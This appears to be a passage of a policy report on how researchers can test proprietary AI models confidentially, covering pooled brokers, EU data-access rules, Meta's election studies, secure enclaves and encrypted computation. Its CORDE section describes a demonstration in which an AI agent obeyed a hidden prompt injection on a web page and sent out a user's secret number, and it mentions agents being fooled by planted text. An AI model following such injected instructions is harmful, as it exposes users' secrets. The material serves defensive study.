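In the most serious cases, the broker would give the developer the content and the sender's name. The contract would have to list these cases in advance, such as when someone has stolen a team's login, is attacking real systems, or has obtained usable instructions for a weapon capable of mass killing. Two people from different organisations would have to agree to each disclosure. The developer would receive the flagged requests but not the team's other traffic. The broker would tell the team at once unless doing so would help an attacker, and would publish the number of disclosures each year.

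If classifiers flagged 5% of the 320,000 requests and each flagged request took two minutes to check, one person would need 533 hours, or about 13 weeks of full-time work, to check them all. Because the teams share an account, a suspension provoked by one team also cuts off the others. If each of the 40 teams has a 1% chance of provoking a suspension, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%.

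The broker could reduce both problems by attaching a random project number to each team's requests. The developer could then send one alert for many requests and block one study without closing the account. However, the developer could also tell from the numbers which requests belong together, even after deleting the text.

### How many suspects remain

Pooling hides the sender's identity less well than the number of teams suggests. Suppose the developer sees the university team's prompts in the shared traffic and knows that two of the 40 teams have published on models that conceal their mistakes. It gives each of those two a 45% chance of being the sender, and each of the other 38 a 1 in 380 chance.

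Entropy measures how uncertain the developer is. To calculate it, multiply each team's probability p by ln(1/p) and add up the results. The exponential of the entropy is the effective number of suspects, which is the number of equally likely teams that would leave the developer just as uncertain:

N = exp(Σ p ln(1/p))

If all 40 teams were equally likely, N would be 40. Here the two known teams each have a probability of 0.45, and the other 38 share the remaining 0.10. The known teams contribute 2 × 0.45 × ln(1/0.45), or about 0.72, to the entropy, and the others contribute 0.10 × ln(380), or about 0.59. The entropy is therefore about 1.31, and N is about 3.7. Even that may overstate the anonymity the pool provides, because a developer that accused one of the two known teams would be right 45% of the time.

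Adding teams barely helps if they work on other topics. With 80 teams, 78 of them sharing the 10%, N rises only to 4.0. If the original pool of 40 had ten teams known for the topic, each with a 9% chance, N would be about 15. A broker that wants to hide its researchers should therefore recruit several teams that study the same topic.

The developer's systems can see the content of the requests whatever the value of N. If the developer stores the 8,000 requests and replies, it can find the hypothesis and the 15-point gap without knowing whose they are. Pooling makes it harder for the developer to suspend a critic's account or refuse the critic's next grant. Pooling alone does not prevent early warning or contamination, so the team would still depend on the developer's promise not to keep or read the text.

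### Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

The European Union already has brokers with legal powers, although they handle access to online platforms' data, not to AI models. Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers obtain non-public data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content. Each member state has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, and the one in the platform's home country, usually Ireland, vets the researchers and sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data.

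*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (European Commission, 2025) sets out the procedure. Applicants must show that they belong to a research organisation, declare that they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and promise to publish their results free of charge. The coordinator has 80 working days to decide, and it also chooses how the researchers will access the data. It may have the platform send them the data or require them to work in a secure processing environment run by the platform or a third party. The operator must keep logs that identify who used the environment, so a platform that runs it may hold the record of the work of the researchers studying it.

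The regulation also bars the platform from restricting standard analytical tools unless the request specifies the restriction. Commercial considerations can change the means of access but don't automatically justify a refusal. A platform that disputes a request can ask the coordinator to amend it, then propose mediation at its own expense. If mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands. Mediation can take 65 working days to arrange and finish, which would be far too slow for a suspected cyberattack. The regulation doesn't provide for the platform to review papers before publication, though a coordinator may consider proposed non-disclosure agreements when setting the conditions.

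Researchers get little confidentiality about their subject, because once the coordinator issues a request, it publishes the research topic, the platform's name and a description of the data. It can also give the platform the researchers' names if access requires it. If a broker for AI research published its approved projects in this way, it would help the developer match pooled prompts to a team.

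The system has been slow to produce research. By 19 May 2026 the coordinators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In September they had still approved none, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. On 19 February 2026 the Irish coordinator rejected the application on five of seven criteria, including the researchers' status, independence and security. Two of the team's members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure.

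Researchers have done no better where platforms screen requests themselves, as they do for public data under a separate part of Article 40. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) reports that a tracker of researchers' applications to X recorded nobody who had received direct access. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing this access, and accepted X's revised remedies in July 2026.

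These rules now extend to one AI company, OpenAI, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026 (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Vetted researchers could then ask for data that OpenAI holds about ChatGPT, perhaps including data from its tests of new features. The designation doesn't make researchers' prompts to OpenAI's models any more private.

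### Secure environments for health records and official statistics

Statistics offices and health services have long let researchers analyse confidential records in secure research environments. Researchers log in to computers that the host controls and work on the data there, but can't copy them out. Before a table or graph leaves the system, the host's staff check that nobody could identify a person from it. They may, for instance, block a table that describes only two or three patients. Many hosts in Britain and elsewhere use the Five Safes framework to judge whether the project, people, setting, data and outputs are safe.

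OpenSAFELY, a British system for studying patient records, keeps researchers further from the data by having them write their code on dummy records. The system then runs the code on the real records and keeps a public log of the jobs, so anyone can see what the researchers asked. This suits a health service that must justify its use of patients' records, but it would not work for a team that needs to keep its test set private.

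These environments protect patients and households from the researcher, and the host can see the researcher's work. That is tolerable because a statistics office seldom has a stake in the finding, though a health service might if the study measured its own waiting times. An AI developer nearly always has a stake in a study of its model, so someone else would have to be the host. A broker could still copy the practice of checking outputs for one publicly stated purpose. For example, it could check a red-teaming paper for working weapon instructions and have no right to object to anything else.

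### Meta's 2020 election studies

In 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, began a joint project with outside academics on how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US election. The founders of Social Science One, which arranges partnerships between companies and academics, recommended the project's two academic leads to Meta, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*. Those leads, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, then recruited the rest of the academic team.

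The project also had a rapporteur, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who observed more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He described what he saw to Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. Meta kept its users' raw data, and the academics checked code and watched on shared screens as Meta's researchers ran it. The academics had the final word on study design and the interpretation of results, but Meta could refuse anything on privacy or legal grounds and did not let the academics invent new features to test.

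Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but did not recommend the project as a model, calling it "independence by permission". One team had asked for data on which users followed each other, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the company could have supplied network data, and that another team on the project had a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had concealed this or there had been a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

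Meta also influenced the order of publication. Its researchers recommended finishing first the experiments they expected to show the smallest effects. These experiments were also the quickest to analyse, so the choice does not prove manipulation, but it meant that the first headlines were mostly favourable to Meta.

One of the project's rules would have helped the university team by keeping the results from Meta employees outside the research team, including executives, until a few weeks before publication. The partners relaxed the rule once the first papers were out. Academics could then present unfinished work at conferences after a privacy review, and Meta's researchers could share the same results inside the company.

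The rule on early results didn't stop Meta from promoting its own interpretation. Meta wanted to release a statement by Nick Clegg, a senior executive, before the papers came out. Stroud and Tucker objected, and Meta waited. Wagner thought some of the statement's claims went beyond the evidence. Columbia Journalism Review repeats a report that Meta asked *Science* to add a question mark to its headline "Wired to Split" and that the journal defended its presentation as fair. Meta wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence".

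The precedents and the pooled broker compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Who sees the queries | Who holds the logs | Who reviews outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, secure environment | Possibly the operator (the platform or a third party) | The operator | No platform review in the regulation |
| Health and statistics environments | The host | The host | The host, to protect the people in the data |
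| Meta's election studies | Meta's researchers | Meta | Meta, on privacy and legal grounds |
| Pooled broker for hosted models | The developer, without names, and the broker, with names | The broker, if the developer grants ZDR | The broker, only for dangerous material |

### Money and staff

A broker that depends on a developer's money could lose it by protecting a critic. Secrecy about funding makes this worse, as when Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI kept contributors to FrontierMath from learning who had paid for it. Free credits create a similar dependence. For short prompts like the university team's, a broker could refuse credits and have a public funder pay the $40,000 for all 40 studies, probably less than one employee's salary. Agents that work for hours cost far more to test, so credits would be harder to refuse.

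Brundage and colleagues recommend requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and call for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. A broker could go further by limiting the share of its income that comes from any one developer. It could also require developers to pay several years' contributions into a foundation in advance, so that none could withdraw its money after an unwelcome paper. Refusing company money altogether favours well-funded researchers. Wagner noted that the academics in Meta's project used their universities' resources to hire research assistants and a public relations firm, which scholars in many other countries couldn't have done.

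Staff may also move between broker and developer. An employee who leaves the broker for a developer knows which teams are studying what, and one who comes from the developer may side too readily with former colleagues over an alert. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods in both directions. Six months would be long enough to protect the university team's unpublished work, because the team publishes on day 91, but it wouldn't protect a team that abandoned its work and never wanted anyone to know about it. The broker should let only two or three people see the list that links project numbers to names. Its reviewers could sign the declaration that the EU regulation requires of outside experts, which rules out financial or personal ties to either side and any interest in the outcome.

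### Subpoenas and breaches

A broker that kept forty teams' logs in one place would be a target for legal demands and theft. A company suing one researcher could demand the broker's records, much as X has demanded internal records from Media Matters in its lawsuit. A court could also bar the broker from deleting records, as happened to OpenAI in 2025.

A broker should delete a study's logs soon after publication, so that it has none to hand over if someone demands them. It should promise to tell a team about any demand for records of its study, unless a court forbids this, so that the team can contest the demand. Different organisations could keep the logs and the list of names. In the United States, a Certificate of Confidentiality lets health researchers refuse to disclose data that identify the people they study, even in most court proceedings, and legislators could create a similar protection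 for brokers' records.

A breach would do more damage at a broker than at a single university. If each of the 40 teams has a 1% chance per year of leaking its test set, an average of 0.4 test sets leak each year. A broker that holds copies of all 40 and has the same 1% chance of a breach adds another 0.4 per year on average, but all 40 would leak at once, along with the names. The broker may have better security than a university department, but it is a more tempting target.

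Encryption with divided keys would help protect the logs from thieves and subpoenas. The broker, the team and an independent trustee would each hold a key, and any two keys would open the team's logs. The broker and the team could check an ordinary alert together, and the trustee would take the team's place if the team were under suspicion. A thief who broke into the broker alone couldn't read the logs without a second key. A court could still order the other key-holders to cooperate, but it would have to order them separately, and each could object.

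*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) compares such arrangements to a safety-deposit box that opens only with several keys. It calls the underlying difficulty the "recursive oversight problem". An overseer brought in to control a flow of information ends up knowing more than anyone else and could misuse that knowledge. A broker would know the names, prompts and results of every research team it serves, possibly across several developers, whereas each developer would see only the traffic to its own models.

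### The broker's power over researchers

A broker can delay or refuse access. The EU's deadline of 80 working days is 16 weeks. If the university team had to wait that long for approval, it would still be waiting on day 91, when it could have published by using the public API. A broker might also favour well-known laboratories or, because it depends on developers' cooperation, reject subjects that could annoy them, even if no developer asked it to. Rejected teams would find this hard to prove, because the broker could always cite a weak protocol.

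A broker keeps control over access after approving researchers. According to an outline on Mondaq, the Irish procedure includes continuing checks that researchers are keeping to the terms, and they can lose access at any time. A broker for AI research would have the same power through its protocols, and losing an account halfway through a study would hurt a team as much as being suspended by the developer.

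The broker should therefore decide within about two weeks, give written reasons and let researchers appeal to someone it doesn't employ. It should also publish how many applications it refuses, by subject, so that outsiders could notice if it rejected most studies of one developer's models. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. A similar body could inspect brokers, including their records of who opened the logs.

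Competition among brokers would also help. If several had agreements with the same developer, a team that one broker rejected could take its logs to another. But dividing the 40 teams among four brokers would leave about ten in each pool, making it easier for the developer to guess which team sent a request. Researchers should also keep the right to buy access in their own names, so that if a broker refuses them, they lose confidentiality but can still do the study.

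## Secure enclaves and encrypted computation

Even with a broker, the university team depends on the developer's promise not to store or read its prompts. Engineers are trying to replace that promise with something the team can check. Their most advanced tool is the secure enclave, a protected part of a processor designed to keep the machine's operator from reading its memory.

### How an enclave hides a prompt

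Suppose the developer offered its model to the university team in this way, following the steps in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026).

The developer first publishes the software that will run in the enclave, or lets an auditor the team trusts inspect it. Whoever inspects the code needs to confirm that the software can't send prompts elsewhere and that no administrator can log in and change it. If the build is reproducible, anyone who compiles the published code gets an identical file and therefore the same hash, a short fingerprint that changes if a single character of the file changes.

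When the enclave starts, the chip computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads, from the firmware to the program that runs the model. It signs these hashes with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The signed statement is called an attestation, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm a genuine chip signed it. The enclave also creates a fresh pair of encryption keys and includes the public key in the attestation.

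The team requests the attestation and includes a random number, so that the developer can't send an old attestation. The team then checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the published code. If they match, it uses the public key to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave, and sends its prompts through that connection.

The developer loads the weights into the same enclave, where the model answers the requests. The chip encrypts everything in memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave stops. The replies go back to the team encrypted, and nothing else leaves except what both sides have agreed to release. The developer would still know whose account sent the requests, when they arrived and roughly how long they were.

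This assumes that each side can read all the code, but a developer may want to hide how it runs its model, and an evaluator may want to hide how it scores the replies. Trask and colleagues solve this by letting each side black out parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list, such as one that adds two tables of numbers, and that none of these functions can send data out of the enclave.

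### What the team would still have to trust

The team would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. If the secrets in the chip leaked, someone could forge an attestation for software that copies every prompt. The manufacturer's lowest-level firmware is also closed, so outsiders can't rebuild it. Trask and colleagues think this is tolerable because every customer gets the same firmware, which an operator can't alter to target one team.

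The claim that a company running a secure enclave couldn't read the data inside without the manufacturer's help, even by physically inspecting the memory, now looks too optimistic. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a cheap device placed between a server's memory and its processor. It let them recover keys that Intel's chips use to sign attestations. The attack requires physical access to the server, which an outside hacker would seldom get but a developer with its own data centre already has.

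Information can also leak through timing. Many systems save their work on the opening of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt starts the same way, which makes the second reply faster. A developer that suspected what the team was testing could pose as a customer, send a likely opening and time the reply. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, studied this leak in software for running models on personal computers. With each of four models, they could perfectly separate saved openings from new ones, even over a real long-distance connection. Giving every customer a separate cache prevents this leak, though it makes replies somewhat slower. The sizes and timings of encrypted replies can also hint at their subject, as the *Whisper Leak* experiment showed, so the service should pad its replies or send them whole.

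### The 2024 trial

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a trial that OpenMined ran in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI published in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, for the institute's confidential tests.

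Each organisation kept its asset on its own server, along with a made-up version in the same format. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the made-up versions, and both organisations reviewed and approved it. The enclave ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud on an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, a graphics chip widely used for AI. After the approvals, the software sent the model and the questions to the enclave over encrypted connections, ran the test and gave the results to the researcher who had started it. It then shut the enclave down and removed what was left.

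Anthropic could read the evaluation code but not the questions, according to Beers and Toner. In a real test, if the university team's code counted replies that mention a bug, the developer could work out the team's hypothesis from it. The team could avoid this by having the enclave return the raw replies and scoring them on its own machines. The institute couldn't see the model's weights, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that it could see the architecture, meaning how the model's layers fit together. That would also matter in a real test, because developers treat architecture as a trade secret.

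The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the steps that people carried out took most of the rest. Beers and Toner put the run at "under two hours", which is consistent but much less precise. If each of a broker's 40 teams needed such a call, the calls would take almost 19 hours, with staff from both sides on every one. But approving a test of 8,000 requests needn't take longer than approving a test of five.

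The trial's organisers said that larger tests would require scheduling work across many GPUs and preventing the timing of messages between them from revealing secrets about the model. They also wanted to hide the architecture and shorten the approval process. Participants said the checks had exposed them to too much technical detail, and asked for something as simple as the padlock that web browsers show for a secure connection.

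### The 2026 trials with real secrets

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in a secure enclave. The enclave ran on Google's own cloud, with an Intel processor and one H100 GPU.

AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested the model on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI held the keys to the prompts and the outputs, and its staff graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft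 used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google couldn't see the evaluators' prompts or the responses, and the evaluators couldn't see the weights.

According to the technical report, AVERI could not inspect everything that ran beside its prompts, because Gemini relied on some proprietary code that Google's engineers couldn't replace with open-source code during the project. Nobody outside Google could rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because the build uses private signing keys. A Google service also signed and checked the attestation. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement.

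Enclaves protect customers from the cloud company, so these weaknesses matter more when that company also owns the model. In 2024 the cloud company was Microsoft, which owned neither the model nor the questions. In 2026 it was Google, which also owned the model, so the party AVERI wanted to keep out had physical control of the hardware. The trials still made misuse of the prompts much harder than a promise not to log them would have. Google would have had to deliberately subvert its own system to read them, whereas with an ordinary API an employee only has to open a log.

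The report doesn't give the model's scores or a measured slowdown. Like the account of the 2024 trial, it cites NVIDIA's 2023 figure of less than 5%. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues benchmarked the H100 in 2024 and found a slowdown below 7% for most typical requests and close to zero for larger models. A 5% slowdown would add about $50 to the price of the university team's $1,000 study if the developer passed on the full cost.

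Researchers disagree about how close this is to working on the largest models. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that confidential evaluations needed "significant efficiency improvements" before they were viable for frontier systems. Brundage also co-wrote the later technical report, which says the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review rather than computing. The two statements are compatible if the second applies only to models that fit on one GPU. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 of them for the weights alone. The messages between those chips would also need to be encrypted, which neither trial tested.

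### Confidential inference as a product

Cloud companies already sell enclaves, and some run AI models in them as a service called confidential inference. The customer doesn't have to negotiate each test, because the provider's software is the same for everyone. Microsoft previewed such a service in 2024. Apple's Private Cloud Compute works on similar principles, and Apple publishes records of its software so that outsiders can check what is running. In June, Google Cloud (2026) said it had built a platform with Apple, Intel and NVIDIA that lets Private Cloud Compute run on Google's machines.

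Google has its own equivalent, Private AI Compute. The security company NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing it, covering the safety modules and the servers that run the model but not the AMD-based platform on which part of the system's confidentiality depends. A small university team has no staff to read the code, so an outside review like this is the best it could hope for.

Medicine may be ahead of AI safety in using these methods. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that hospitals can now have medical models tested on patient data without exposing either the data or the model's code. Medical models are often much smaller than general chatbots, and privacy laws require hospitals to protect patient data.

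None of this yet lets the university team use the leading chatbots confidentially. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, describe OpenAI's and Anthropic's work on confidential inference as still under way. If those companies offer it, researchers could use it without revealing which study they were running, and red-teamers could choose each prompt after reading the last reply, which was hard in the two trials because both sides approved the whole test beforehand.

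### Computing on encrypted data

Two other methods keep the prompt secret without relying on a chip. One is homomorphic encryption, which lets someone without the key do calculations on encrypted numbers. The team would encrypt its prompt and keep the key. The developer would run the model on the encrypted prompt using its own servers, so the weights would never leave the developer. The reply would also be encrypted, and only the team could open it.

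Computing on encrypted data is extremely slow. The schemes that researchers use for language models can add and multiply encrypted numbers, but they have to approximate the model's other steps with long chains of multiplications. Each multiplication adds a small error, and the computer has to run a slow refresh step before the errors grow large enough to ruin the answer.

Secure multiparty computation splits the secret between several computers. To multiply a secret 7 by 3, for example, the team can split 7 into 107 and −100 and give one part to each of two computers. They return 321 and −300, which add up to 21. If the team chooses the split at random, neither computer learns anything about the 7. The developer can split its weights in the same way. But multiplying two split numbers takes extra messages between the computers, and a large model does billions of multiplications for every word.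 The method also fails if the computers pool their parts, so someone other than the developer has to run at least one of them.

Encrypted computation is much slower than ordinary computation. Jungho Moon and colleagues' THOR (2024) used homomorphic encryption to run BERT-base, a model with about 110 million weights that classifies text instead of writing it. Processing one passage of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) took about ten minutes on a single GPU. Ye Dong and colleagues' PUMA (2023) used multiparty computation among three computers to run Llama 7B, which has 7 billion weights, and needed about five minutes to write one token.

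If the university team's 8,000 replies averaged 200 tokens, PUMA would take about 15 years to generate them. These figures are two to three years old, and later systems may be much faster. A system 1,000 times faster would finish in under six days, but Llama 7B is much smaller than the models the team would want to study. For now, encrypted computation is realistic only for small models and short texts, such as a classifier that scores a few hundred sentences.

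Encrypted computation would also prevent the developer from monitoring for misuse. The developer could run its classifier on the encrypted prompt, but only the research team could decrypt the result, and an attacker in the team's place would have no reason to share it with the developer.

### Proofs that don't hide the prompts

Zero-knowledge proofs, sometimes mentioned alongside these methods, solve a different problem. They let someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, so a developer could prove that a particular set of weights produced a particular reply while keeping the weights secret. The university team would then know that the developer hadn't switched to a more careful model when it recognised the test. The journalist who reran the prompts on day 95 could also check whether the model had changed.

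The developer has to run the model on the prompt to produce the proof, so it normally sees the prompt. Bucknall and colleagues found that two proposed auditing systems built on zero-knowledge proofs assume that the model's owner can see the whole audit. They also knew of no work on proving cryptographically that an API's operator isn't keeping logs. Such a proof would be hard to design because a computer can produce the correct output and still save a copy of the prompt. An enclave can address both problems because its attestation identifies the software that handles the prompt and can also cover the weights.

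### Putting the weights on someone else's machine

The developer could instead give a copy of its weights to a neutral host, such as a national computing centre or a government's AI security institute. Researchers would send their prompts there, and the developer would see only what the host chose to pass on. This needs no new cryptography. Amazon already runs its own copies of some Claude models for its Bedrock customers, so developers sometimes let other companies hold their weights.

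Developers sell models through paying partners, but Trask and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no outside evaluator that had ever received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark. Whoever hosted the weights would need security as good as the developer's, enough chips to run the model, and a new copy each time the developer released a version. A government host might also have its own interest in the results, for example if it was buying the model for its army.

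Moving the model doesn't by itself make the prompts private. Ibrahim and colleagues found that software for running models locally left readable prompts in memory after the model had answered, and that some applications saved them to disk. The most worrying finding for a shared host was a flaw in llama.cpp, a popular program for running open-weight models, that let one logged-in user restore another user's saved conversation in all 200 attempts. They tested consumer software, and a professional host would presumably do better, but a host serving 40 competing research teams would have to prevent all of these leaks.

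Having a neutral host run the enclave would fix the main weakness of the 2026 trials. The developer couldn't tamper with the hardware, and the host couldn't read the weights or the prompts. An attacker would need to both subvert the host's machine and defeat the enclave. The 2024 trial, which ran on Microsoft's cloud, had roughly this layout, but it used only a public model and public questions.

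### Investigating misuse inside the enclave

An enclave that hides a researcher's prompts also hides an attacker's. Google could accept this in the 2026 trials because it had chosen its partners, but a developer selling to anonymous customers would want to be able to investigate suspicious activity. It could run its classifiers inside the enclave and release only a category and severity, as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing does for customers' stored text, though a category is sometimes not enough to tell a developer what happened.

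Shiina and colleagues at the company Acompany propose a rule they call "confine or declare". Text from a user stays inside the enclave by default. Before the system releases any of that text, or any summary or report based on it, it must record exactly what is leaving, who will receive it and why. The user can read this log. A separate enclave keeps it and numbers the entries, so the user can tell if the provider has deleted one or is showing a different log.

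A demonstration of the system, CORDE, used an invented secret. A user told an AI agent a reference number, asked it not to share the number, and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the number to another address, and the agent obeyed. Its answer mentioned only the opening hours, but the user found the request to the other address in the log. The user reported the incident to the provider with the number blacked out. A second AI agent, running inside the enclave, then read the saved conversation and reported the cause without revealing the number. CORDE logged that report before the provider received it.

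On 723 test tasks that frequently called outside services, CORDE raised the average time from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, or 0.44%. The versions with and without the log both ran in an enclave, so the increase comes from the log alone. The log matched all 13,402 outside requests the test servers received. The test used one H100 and an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, so it provides little evidence about larger systems.

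For a developer investigating one account, keeping the account's conversations in encrypted form is better than deleting them and keeping only a running total of the classifier's scores, because an agent could later search the conversations for a newly discovered attack. The developer's staff would still read only the agent's report.

But the demonstration had a cooperative user, who noticed the problem and asked for help. An attacker could also read the log, and would learn that the developer was investigating and what it had found. A developer could ask to delay such entries, but this would weaken the protection for everyone else. With a 90-day delay, the university team would find out on day 112, three weeks after its paper came out, that someone had asked about its study on day 22.

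An attacker could also fool the investigating agent by planting text in a conversation to persuade it that everything was innocent. In the demonstration, the first agent obeyed similar text on a web page despite instructions to treat web pages as untrusted data. CORDE also isn't designed to combine data from several users, so it can't detect an attack divided among many accounts. Detecting such attacks is one of the developers' main reasons for monitoring.

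CORDE therefore lets the developer diagnose faults and look into a single account, but not investigate in secret or connect accounts. Those gaps matter less for researchers whom a broker or developer has already vetted. If the developer asked the agent what the university team was studying, the question might stay hidden, but the answer would appear in the log. By checking the log, the team could get evidence that the developer had early warning, and no other arrangement offers such evidence. Shiina and colleagues assume that the provider won't cheat in ways that leave a visible trace, for example by hiding a coded message in a report. They don't try to prevent timing leaks or control what the provider does with the information it receives.

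### The designs compared

The table shows how each design would affect a team studying a proprietary model. If a design runs on the developer's servers, the developer would still see which account sent each request and when.

| Design | What the developer still sees | Cost | Readiness | Whom the team must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API with zero data retention | The text while the model answers, and flagged text under some terms | Little or none | Available to approved customers | The developer |
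| Enclave for one agreed evaluation | The evaluator's name and any code it hasn't hidden | Below 5% in computing (NVIDIA's figure), plus staff time | Trials in 2024 and 2026, on one GPU | Chip makers, whoever checks the attestation, and any code nobody inspected |
| Confidential inference service | Approximate length of requests | Probably similar in computing, without separate approvals | On sale for some models, in development at OpenAI and Anthropic | Chip makers and whoever reviewed the provider's code |
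| Enclave with a disclosure log | Whatever the log records | 0.44% more than the enclave alone | Research prototype | As above, and that the provider avoids cheating that leaves a trace |
| Homomorphic encryption | Approximate length of requests | Ten minutes for a short text on a very small model (2024) | Research | The encryption, and the developer to run the right model |
| Secure multiparty computation | Approximate length of requests | Five minutes per token with 7 billion weights (2023) | Research | That the computers' operators don't pool their parts |
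| Zero-knowledge proof | All the text | Extra computing for each proof | Research | The developer, for privacy |
| Neutral host | Only what the host passes on | A secure site and enough chips for the model | No known case with a frontier model and a private test set | The host |
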